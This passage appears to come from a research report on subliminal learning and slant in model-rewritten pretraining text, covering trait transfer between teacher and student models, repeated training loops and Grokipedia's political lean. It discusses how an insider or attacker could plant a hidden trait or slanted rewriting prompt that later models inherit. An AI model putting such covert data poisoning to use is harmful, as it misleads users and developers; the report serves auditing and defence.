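Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a more general explanation. As Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, it rests on an approximation:

log *P*(*r* | *q*, *s*) ≈ ⟨ψ(*s*), φ(*q*, *r*)⟩

*P*(*r* | *q*, *s*) is the probability that a model gives response *r* to request *q* under a standing instruction *s*, for example to love dolphins. ψ(*s*) is a list of numbers that depends only on the instruction, and φ(*q*, *r*) is a list that depends only on the request and the response. The angle brackets mean multiplying the lists' matching entries and adding the products.

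A standing instruction makes every possible response more or less likely, even on unrelated subjects. An instruction to love dolphins, for example, makes some descriptions of a microscope slightly more likely and others slightly less. Training a student model on many of the favoured responses pushes it in the same direction as the instruction would.

If this is right, a model could pass on a trait without writing anything. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored existing pairs of better and worse answers by how well a biasing instruction explained the preference for the better one, then trained student models on the highest-scoring pairs, and the students acquired the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for a preference for owls in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Model-based filters might have a similar effect if they kept the pages that best matched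 the filtering model's own leanings. However, these experiments selected examples for one chosen trait, which ordinary quality filters do not do.

The formula is an approximation, and even if it fits short answers well, it may not fit long web pages. It also assumes that φ is roughly the same across model families, so it predicts that a trait can pass between them.

### A single internal direction

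Blank and colleagues examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent the text it is processing. Adding a fixed list, known as a steering vector, to these activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it more cheerful.

The researchers calculated the average difference between a teacher's activations with and without an instruction to love cats. They treated this difference as a steering vector and ran several tests with number sequences:

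- The activations of a student trained on the teacher's numbers moved in much the same direction. Those of a student trained on neutral numbers hardly did.
- When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, but left the instruction in place, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference.
- When they removed the instruction and added the direction instead, the numbers passed on the preference again.
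- When they undid the change along the student's own learned direction, more than half of its preference disappeared.

They found that a single direction also accounted for most of the effect in computer code and in the paraphrases from the tiger-loving teacher. This makes it less likely that paraphrases carry the trait only because the filters missed a few stray words.

The account may explain why results vary so much by animal. Across 16 animals, a preference transferred best when its steering vector could change the model's stated favourite. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not change it, and students did not acquire those preferences. However, a simpler measure, the strength of the teacher's own preference, may predict transfer equally well. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of correlation in small models, but could no longer detect it once they accounted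 for that strength.

Blank and colleagues do not claim a complete explanation. Adding the student's direction to an untrained Qwen model reproduced only part of the student's new preference for cats, and the effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 4B. Their results were also less clear when they trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

### From favourite animals to beliefs

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than an attitude to immigration. Blank and colleagues also passed on whole manners of speaking. After training on number sequences from a teacher playing a pirate, a student introduced itself as the captain of the Black Pearl. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can transfer too. Researchers trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student's accuracy at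 counting letters rose by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points with a different training set-up. Training on the original model's own answers produced no gain.

Specific beliefs are harder to transmit. Morgulis and Hewitt tried eight, including "AI is superior to humans" and the false claim that Barack Obama runs Apple. The ordinary method, instructing the teacher to hold the belief, failed to transmit them. Even for animal preferences, it had a meaningful effect in only one of the four models they tested. A stronger method, which alters the teacher's activations directly, made students more likely to produce the target statements, but the probabilities remained low.

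Cho and colleagues found that social biases can also pass to student models through filtered text that looks harmless. They found no meaningful effect with mathematical text, and suggest that mathematical solutions leave little room for stylistic choices. However, Cloud and colleagues transmitted animal preferences through worked mathematics, so mathematical text can sometimes carry a trait. Visible contamination spreads less easily. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that models poisoned upstream usually produce almost no poisoned content in their synthetic data.

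A slightly negative general attitude towards trade unions or nuclear power falls somewhere between a favourite animal and a specific belief. If a model represents the attitude as a single direction, it might transfer the way a preference for dolphins does. None of these studies tested such an attitude at the strength a generator might have by default. The teacher models usually had instructions to hold the trait strongly and express it, or had been trained on it directly.

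### Repeated training and a fixed context

Gisler and colleagues trained their student model on an unusually concentrated set of texts. The set contained 10,000 paraphrases of at most 1,000 sentences, and training passed through it ten times, so the student was trained on a version of each sentence about 100 times. All the text came from one teacher model. In pretraining, a model processes most documents once or a few times, and developers usually mix raw text with the rewrites.

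Repetition may matter less than this comparison suggests. Feng and colleagues trained a student on the same 10,000 number sequences up to 40 times. Most versions of the student still acquired less of the preference than students trained twice on 25,800 different sequences. A pretraining corpus contains far more varied examples than either set.

Many of the experiments also differ from pretraining in that they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, whereas pretraining adjusts all the weights. Subliminal learning can also occur when all the weights are trained, contrary to what some researchers concluded, but the student then seems to need much more data. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, Feng and colleagues found that a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained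 named them 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

Feng and colleagues conclude that an audit of synthetic data should consider how a developer will use the data, because the same data can have almost no effect in one training set-up and a strong effect in another. This complicates testing a corpus by training a small model on it first.

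The student's context may be a bigger obstacle to transfer in pretraining. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues had found that the effect weakened when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's. Gisler and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiment by showing the student the same instruction and source sentence that the teacher had seen before each paraphrase. A model in pretraining normally sees only the rewrite, not the generator's instruction or the original page. Without that context, wording choices that reflect a preference may be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in style. No experiment described here measures how much of the paraphrase effect would remain.

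### Transfer between model families

In many rewriting pipelines, the model that rewrites the text differs from the model trained on it. Niklaus and colleagues, for instance, used SmolLM2 as their main generator and trained their student models from scratch. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether traits can pass between different models, and the evidence on this conflicts.

Several results suggest that wording carries a trait poorly, or not at all, from one model family to another. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from the Nemotron family showed no real gain from the letter-counting teacher, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. Blank and colleagues tested whether a direction taken from one model helped it predict biased text from another. OLMo's directions made number sequences written by Qwen harder to predict and had no effect on the ordinary prose.

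Other experiments did find transfer. Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between model families through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. Later work reviewed by Feng and colleagues found that people and model judges could often identify subtle traces of the preference by reading those answers, so the student models may have learned partly from meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method also affects different student models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between families through number sequences too.

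Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained thousands of student models on number sequences and varied what each shared with its teacher. They counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table covers only those students, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
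|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and corpora | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

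The result in every row is well above chance. For pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model, 774 students exceeded every control, while random relabelling of the students produced more than 229 such students only 5% of the time. The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, contrary to what earlier failures had suggested, though it is usually much smaller without them. The largest increases between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

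Cho and colleagues found a similar gap with more ordinary text. On their bias measure, a Mistral student shifted by 19.3 points after training on text from its own model family and by 6.6 points with text from another. An OLMo student shifted by 13.5 points with text from its own family and slightly in the opposite direction (−2.7) with text from another.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the effect. A single student from another family could easily show no effect even if a small one would appear across thousands of students. Both explanations can also be partly right. Some of a teacher's wording choices may reflect associations that most models share, as the log-linear account assumes, while others depend on one model's particular weights.

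Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. In separate experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Transfer from small to large models is the relevant direction for rewriting pipelines, which often pair a small generator with a larger student. However, a text corpus records only the tokens the generator chose, which gives the student much less information than the full set of probabilities.

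The largest effects occur when the student starts as a copy of its generator. Such a student already has the generator's ordinary habits, so it can acquire only traits added to the generator later, such as a preference that a developer or an insider put into its instructions. These effects therefore apply mainly to slant that someone chose. A generator's accidental habits could be new to an unrelated student, but transfer to such students is weakest.

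### Students at different stages of pretraining

All the language-model experiments described here started with a student that had already learned to predict language, rather than pretraining one from scratch on a biased teacher's text. Tang and colleagues came closest to testing pretraining, because they used base models and checkpoints from different points in a pretraining run.

Copies saved early in training acquired little from number sequences, even when their teachers had a near-perfect preference for the animal. The effect rose sharply later in training, at a point that varied by model. In one Pythia model, a copy saved 85,000 steps into a 143,000-step run still acquired little as a student, although the numbers it wrote as a teacher had a larger effect on later copies. The abilities to pass on a trait and to acquire one therefore seem to develop separately.

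When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, they became able to acquire a preference much sooner, between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The teachers were also trained differently in the two sets of experiments, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

These results suggest that a model may be fairly insensitive to such signals during the first part of pretraining, at least when it learns from text alone. They do not show what would happen if the signals continued throughout the run, because each saved copy was trained only briefly on biased text. The closest match in practice would be if a developer used a copy of a partly trained model to rewrite text for the rest of that model's own training. Teacher and student would then share most of their training history, and the student might already be sensitive to the signals.

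## What happens when rewriting and training are repeated

A model trained partly on rewritten text may later rewrite text for its successor. Text can also pass through several models, because developers reuse one another's rewritten corpora and models write some new web pages. A slant that is small after one round could then grow, settle at some level or fade.

### How much slant carries over

Let *L*ₙ be the slant in the text that the *n*th generator writes. Suppose its successor picks up a fraction *a* of this slant in training, then adds an amount *b* through its own habits or instructions. Then

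*L*ₙ₊₁ = *aL*ₙ + *b*

If *a* is between 0 and 1, the slant tends to *b*/(1 − *a*) from any starting point, because at that level each round removes as much slant as it adds. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, a slant of zero rises to 0.10, 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218 over four rounds and approaches 0.25. A slant of 1 falls to 0.7, 0.52 and 0.412 over three rounds and also approaches 0.25. If *b* is zero, the slant tends to zero. If *a* is 1 or more, even a small positive *b* makes the slant grow until it reaches the end of the scale.

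Mixing in raw text lowers *a*. Suppose the value of 0.6 applies to a model trained only on rewritten text. If half the corpus is raw text without slant, *a* falls to about 0.3 and the slant settles at 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. Raw text can also keep the slant from growing indefinitely. A model that exaggerated the slant of its training text by a fifth would have *a* = 1.2 without raw text, but 0.6 with an even mix. Many published recipes are at least half raw text, though earlier models may have written some of it.

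Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit of the same form. In their setting, each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than *δ*, the total bias added stays below

*δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*

The limit is *δ*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the new data that models make. It is 2*δ* if models make half and 5*δ* if they make 80%.

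How much this helps depends on *δ*. In one experiment, half the pictures showed dogs, and the share that models labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points when 80% of the labels were model-made and by 0.3 points when half were. In another, people had labelled the person as female in 70% of pictures of certain activities, but the first model did so in 90%. After 16 rounds, later models did so in 97% when 80% of the labels were model-made and in 95% when half were. Most of that bias came from the first model, so the larger share of human labels made little difference.

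The formula applies only if trained models are used as generators. If a developer instead rewrites human text with the same generator for every new model, the slant is *b* each time.

### Rewriting chains without training

Texts can drift through repeated rewriting even if no model is trained on them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites. Each chain used one of six models, which was told either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length after each step.

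Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity stayed close to its original spread when models rephrased texts, but changed more under the two looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

The researchers estimated the value each property was approaching by fitting a straight line that predicts its final value from its starting value. If the line has slope *s* and intercept *I*, repeated chains tend to *I*/(1 − *s*). This is the retention formula with a whole chain treated as one round. The pull towards that value, 1 − *s*, was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Some pretraining prompts, such as the BeyondWeb prompt that continues a web page, resemble looser tasks like continuation.

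A weak pull can look strong after 50 rewrites. If each rewrite retains 98% of a text's distance from the final value, only 36% remains at the end. A single rewrite would show almost no effect, which matches what Perez and colleagues found for reading difficulty. We can therefore infer little from their results about a page that a generator rewrites once or twice. None of the four properties is a political or moral stance, so these chains show that models can pull texts towards a fixed level, but not that they do so for opinions.

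In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how much information survives when models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a driver being fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B had turned it into a report of a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock.

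In a smaller test, models told to preserve the full meaning rephrased 30 news articles 100 times. Accuracy was still falling at the end, and it fell fastest when three models took turns. In the translation chains, stricter prompts preserved more facts, as did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

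These are losses of fidelity, and the study does not test whether the errors favour one side.

### Implanted traits seldom grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested repeated training directly. They trained each first model on examples of one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. That model wrote text, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on it, and this copy wrote the text for the next cycle. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

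Only three of the traits were suitable for testing with free-form documents, the setting closest to pretraining. Across four models and many amounts of data, 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In two of these cases, the trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50.

Chat models gave similar results. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive manner persisted for 20 cycles without growing. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when that model was trained on 26. When the researchers repeated chat experiments that had shown growth, using the same first model and new random seeds, 43 of 170 runs showed growth again. When they also retrained the first model, only one of 170 did.

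Growth usually damaged the text. The most superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, which any developer would notice.

Traits did grow reliably under direct preference optimization, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Roe and colleagues kept training a single model and always marked its latest answers as better than the original model's, so each cycle pushed it further from where it started. Optimism and mysticism rose strongly, often with fairly coherent text. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. A similar test that kept training one model on documents, without preference pairs, showed no growth, so continuing with one model was not enough to cause it.

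This matters for companies that keep updating an assistant on user feedback, but rewriting a corpus involves no such comparison. The document trials are more relevant to pretraining, and their results are reassuring about strong, obvious traits. However, the trials are tiny, with no raw text and far less data than any pretraining run.

### Biases that were already there

Two other studies did find growing bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article by continuing successive passages of the original. They trained the next generation of the model on these versions and repeated the process for ten generations.

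A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before this training and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. When the researchers kept 10% of the real articles in each round, the share ended at 41.9%.

The text deteriorated badly, which casts doubt on the classifier's labels. In one published example, the first trained model repeats a sentence about Donald Trump and deportation several times, and the classifier rates the article as centrist with a probability above 99%. The classifier was trained on normal journalism, so its ratings of such text may mean little. The researchers also describe changes that are easier to interpret, such as "illegal immigrants" replacing the original article's "undocumented immigrants."

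Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender bias with a newer but also small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it wrote itself. It wrote these by either continuing the first 30 tokens of a human biography or writing a new one after seeing three examples. In each round, they either restarted the model before training or kept training the same one.

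In the test, the model chose a person's profession from two options. For each profession, the researchers took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into the single gap shown in the table, in percentage points. Round 0 is the model trained once on human text.

| Training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
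| Restarted model, continuations | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted model, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Same model, continuations | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | Not tested |

In the last row, repeated training on human text did not widen the gap, which suggests that the model-written text caused the widening. The gap widened even though nearly half of each continued biography was still human-written. But it did not keep growing steadily, and in one setting it returned almost to its starting level.

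General benchmarks could miss the change at first. In the first row, the gap rose by more than four points in one round while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at about 42%. By the fifth round, the MMLU score had fallen to between 25% and 39%.

The gap measures the size of a difference but not which sex it favours, so it isn't slant as defined here. Some professions did move in the expected direction. When the researchers kept training the same model on continuations, its accuracy advantage for female nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, and its advantage for male attorneys grew from 21 to 49. Other results look like noise, such as the difference for fashion models, which went from 7 points in favour of men to 19 in favour of women and ended at 24 in favour of men.

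### Why the studies disagree

The retention formula suggests one explanation. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model mostly lacked, then restarted from that model in every cycle. Nothing added to the trait, so *b* was close to zero, and with imperfect copying the trait could only fade or persist. In the other two studies, the model already had a bias and could add to it whenever it wrote. When *b* is positive, a bias that starts low will rise even if *a* is well below 1. The levelling-off in GPT-2 and the early jump in the gender gap in the restarted models both look more like an approach to a fixed level than unlimited growth.

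This explanation has some theoretical support. Roe and colleagues report that *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, proved that an idealised learner's initial biases will grow under repeated training. But the explanation remains a conjecture, because no experiment described here has compared an implanted trait with a model's own habit in the same set-up.

How a model chooses its words may also contribute. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset of identical-looking pictures of healthcare workers, two thirds labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always gives the likeliest label will label every new picture "nurse". If adding these pictures doubles the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples labels in proportion to their frequency keeps the share at 67%.

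They found a similar contrast in text from GPT-2. Over repeated rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most likely wording, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled. Wang and colleagues generated text without sampling, which may have strengthened the political drift. The lack of sampling can't explain the gender result, because Proskurina and colleagues sampled their text.

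The studies also differ in how large an increase they count as growth. The right-leaning share of GPT-2's articles rose by 13.9 points after the first round of training, and the gender gap by at most 7.2. Neither increase would have met the 15-point threshold that Roe and colleagues used, although the scales are not comparable. A threshold that large suits a search for dramatic changes in personality, but a slant could double from 0.02 to 0.04 and still fall far short of it.

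### Slant and model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare content when models train repeatedly on other models' output. Suppose one document in 10,000 expresses a minority view, and a model that expresses the view at the same rate writes 10,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the view. If none does, the next model trained only on those documents has no example of it to learn from. Larger samples make this loss unlikely for all but the rarest content, and adding raw text to the training data can restore lost content.

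Collapse reduces variety, and it also causes slant, a shift in the average view, if the rare views that disappear are mostly on one side of a dispute. The average would shift in the same way if a generator refused to rewrite posts only when they came from one side. If rare views disappear equally from both sides, the average doesn't change.

A slanted generator can also make an unpopular view rarer by moving documents away from it, and the view is then more likely to disappear altogether in later rounds.

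Preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent slant. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles and kept 10% of them in each round. The text stayed coherent, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Since all the human articles were centrist, the model was moving towards its source material, though the researchers call this amplification. Raw text moves a model towards that text's own balance of views.

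They also looked for separate causes inside GPT-2. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with political bias, and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, compared with about 364 expected by chance. The overlap is therefore little evidence of a common cause, though these correlations cannot show what causes either effect.

Roe and colleagues regard collapse as a partial safeguard, because a model whose trait grows too strong usually starts writing nonsense. Developers may notice a model that answers everything with emojis this way. But a slight preference for approving words would not make text incoherent, so they could not rely on nonsense to reveal it.

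### Slants that last without growing

Roe and colleagues consider an attacker who plants a subtle trait in the hope that later models will amplify it, and interpret their results as early evidence that this would probably fail. But someone who wants a lasting slant may not need amplification if the first generator already has the desired slant and later ones keep it.

How long a slant lasts depends on *a*, the fraction of it that carries over to the next generation. Suppose an insider changes the rewriting prompt for one corpus, giving the text a slant of 0.5, and a colleague then restores the old prompt. If *a* = 0.6 and no further slant is added, the slant falls to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.11 over the next three generations. If *a* = 0.95, it takes between 13 and 14 generations to halve. If nobody restores the old prompt, the changed prompt adds *b* in each generation, and the slant settles at *b*/(1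 − *a*).

Correcting the prompt may therefore not be enough if a model trained on the slanted corpus is now doing the rewriting. The developer could return to an earlier generator that wasn't trained on that corpus and use it to rewrite the affected text from the original pages, if it has kept both. Removing only the visibly slanted documents could leave some of the slant behind if subliminal learning also occurs between successive models of the same family.

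No one seems to have measured *a* for a slight slant in a full pretraining pipeline. The 20-cycle result shows that *a* can be close to 1 when the slant is a conspicuous manner of speaking and a small model is trained only on its predecessor's answers. Mixing in raw text and changing the generator should both lower *a*.

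## Evidence from released models and a rewritten encyclopedia

The experiments on repeated training used small models and small sets of text. In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan to do something similar at full scale. His company xAI would use its language model, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result.

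### The case for correcting the corpus

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Musk justified the rewrite by saying that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He had also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

There is a serious argument for rewriting pretraining text. A model learns to predict its training text, so it learns common errors as readily as common truths, and websites often copy an error from one another long after someone has corrected it. A capable model could compare the sources and fix the text once, before training, so developers would not have to train out false beliefs one at a time. Human text also has leanings. The study of political content in pretraining corpora found more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so a rewrite that shifted the average could be more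 accurate than its sources.

The argument holds only if Grok is more reliable than the text it corrects. Grok was trained on the same uncorrected data, and its output would determine what counts as an error. Where it was wrong, it could repeat the mistake on every page that mentioned the subject.

Musk also asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for use in training, facts he described as politically incorrect but true. PolitiFact found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real. Musk's request does not mean that xAI trained on the replies.

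### What the company has disclosed

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, describes its training data only in broad terms. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists "data generated internally" among the pretraining data, and the summary that the company published under European law, SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), uses similar wording. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the company states that it uses models to generate new data. These descriptions would fit a rewritten web, but they would fit synthetic mathematics problems and code equally well. The company has therefore confirmed that it uses model-written text, but not that it carried out Musk's plan.

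xAI has also resisted disclosing more. In December 2025, it sued to block a California law on the disclosure of training data, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The law covers synthetic data, according to CAIDP's background page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The case was before an appeals court in mid-2026. A company would have this commercial reason for secrecy even if its data were not slanted.

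### Grokipedia and its two kinds of article

xAI has published one large rewriting project that outsiders can examine. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had described the method a month earlier. As Fortune (2025) reported, Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, judge what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly. This resembles rephrasing, except that the generator has permission to change the facts.

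Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles and used embeddings to compare them with Wikipedia's, passage by passage. About 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. These had an average similarity to the originals of 0.90, where 1 means identical, and some passages were exact copies. The remaining articles averaged 0.77 but also contained copied text. An article on an Indian power station kept Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

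Articles on disputed subjects were much more likely to be in the less similar group. The notice was missing from 44% of all articles and from 93% of the 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI used different prompts for the two groups.

Grok probably also searched the web for material. *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes another model-written encyclopedia, found traces of search tools in published Grokipedia articles, and pages that merged different people, including a politician and a basketball player. Grokipedia's differences from Wikipedia can therefore come from new sources as well as rewording, so it is not a pure case of rephrasing.

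Searching may have helped with one part of Musk's aim, which was to add missing information. Adair (2026) concluded in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grokipedia is good at finding obscure details, despite its errors.

### Sources and tone

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions. They scored the news outlets cited in each article from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and averaged the scores. Grokipedia articles that stayed close to Wikipedia showed almost no shift. Those that differed more tended to cite outlets further to the right, especially on religion, history, languages and business, though they still relied mostly on left-leaning outlets. The measure is indirect, since a writer can cite a left-leaning newspaper to disagree with it.

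Source quality fell as well. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that outlets that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia has an advantage on a list drawn up by its own editors, but ratings from outside experts gave a similar result.

About 1,000 of Grokipedia's citations link to conversations with Grok. The biography of Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A model's earlier answers can thus become sources for a reference work without any retraining.

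*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The network of who did what to whom was largely the same in both, but Grokipedia's evaluative language was more moralised and focused more on conflict. A fidelity check that compared only people and events would have missed most of this change.

### Biographies of politicians

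Two studies measured slant in the text itself. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,394 members of governments around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. The table shows how often each model rated a biography neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
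|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

The judges differed greatly in strictness, but all four, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral. The researchers had defined neutrality using terms from Wikipedia's policy. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. They did not check the ratings against those of human readers.

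They then related the ratings to each politician's party positions, as coded by experts. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians of the economic right and less favorable to supporters of gay rights, while Wikipedia's were slightly more favorable to supporters of gay rights and of immigration. Party positions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

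Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, asked instead whether a biography sounds as if a conservative or a liberal wrote it. In one example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a 2019 abortion law, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate, he signed". The classifier they used put the probability that the writer supports conservatives near 0% for Wikipedia's sentence and near 100% for Grokipedia's.

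They subtracted the score of each Wikipedia biography from that of its Grokipedia counterpart, which is close to how this report defines slant. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies had moved to the right, by 0.126 on average. The 590 Democratic biographies had an average shift of 0.001, with about half moving each way. The average shift over all 98,013 matched biographies, most of them not of American politicians, was only 0.002, so an audit that reported only this average would have missed the shift among Republicans.

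The gap between the parties looks like favouritism, but Koch and Posztos found a different pattern in November. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the shift was roughly

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A conservative at +0.5 moves 0.18 to the right and a liberal at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.3, so moderate and strong liberals cancel out in the Democratic average. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates the differences between politicians, with an additional push to the right. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

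Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money shifted about as much (0.172) as Republicans in similar races where it had not (0.156). The comparison gives no sign that xAI helped the candidates Musk supported, though it includes only 58 people.

The classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing one, an important weakness that the researchers acknowledge. DeWine's opposition to abortion is a fact about him, and a longer biography may simply include more such facts. However, the pattern also held in the third of pairs that were closest in length.

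The two studies partly conflict. If Grok wrote as a supporter of every politician, it should have portrayed socially liberal ones favourably too, but Vlahos and colleagues found the opposite. Both results could be correct, because that study used politicians from many countries and measured favour towards the person.

Neither study can show why Grokipedia leans as it does. Vlahos and colleagues leave open whether the cause is Grok's training data or its prompts. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect a decision by the creators, because the shift is concentrated in contested articles, but they could not see Grok's instructions. A useful test would be to have several other models rewrite the same biographies with the same prompt.

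### Whether other models have learned from Grokipedia

AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote. Citations do not show that anyone trained a model on it. Klonick and DiResta (2026) explain in *Invisible Source Skew* that an AI system can look up a page while writing an answer, and that what it looks up may differ from what it learned in training.

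None of the studies above presents evidence that a developer trained a model on Grokipedia, though some raise it as a future possibility. A developer could easily do so by accident, because the articles are on the open web and Triedman and Mantzarlis released nearly the whole first version as a dataset. Grok 4.5's pretraining data run to January 2026, three months after Grokipedia launched, so they could include its articles.

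### Models trained largely on synthetic text

In 2023, Microsoft reported that Phi-1.5, a model trained almost entirely on generated textbook-style text, produced less toxic output than comparable models, and gave the absence of web data as a reason. Most people would welcome this change, and it suggests that a synthetic corpus can alter how a model writes as well as its test scores.

Phi's developers also left out some knowledge on purpose, to free more of a small model's capacity for reasoning. Microsoft's 2024 report on Phi-3 gives the result of a particular football match as an example of what they removed from their web data. Although this was filtering and not rewriting, it shows that a gap in a model's knowledge may come from a deliberate and harmless choice.

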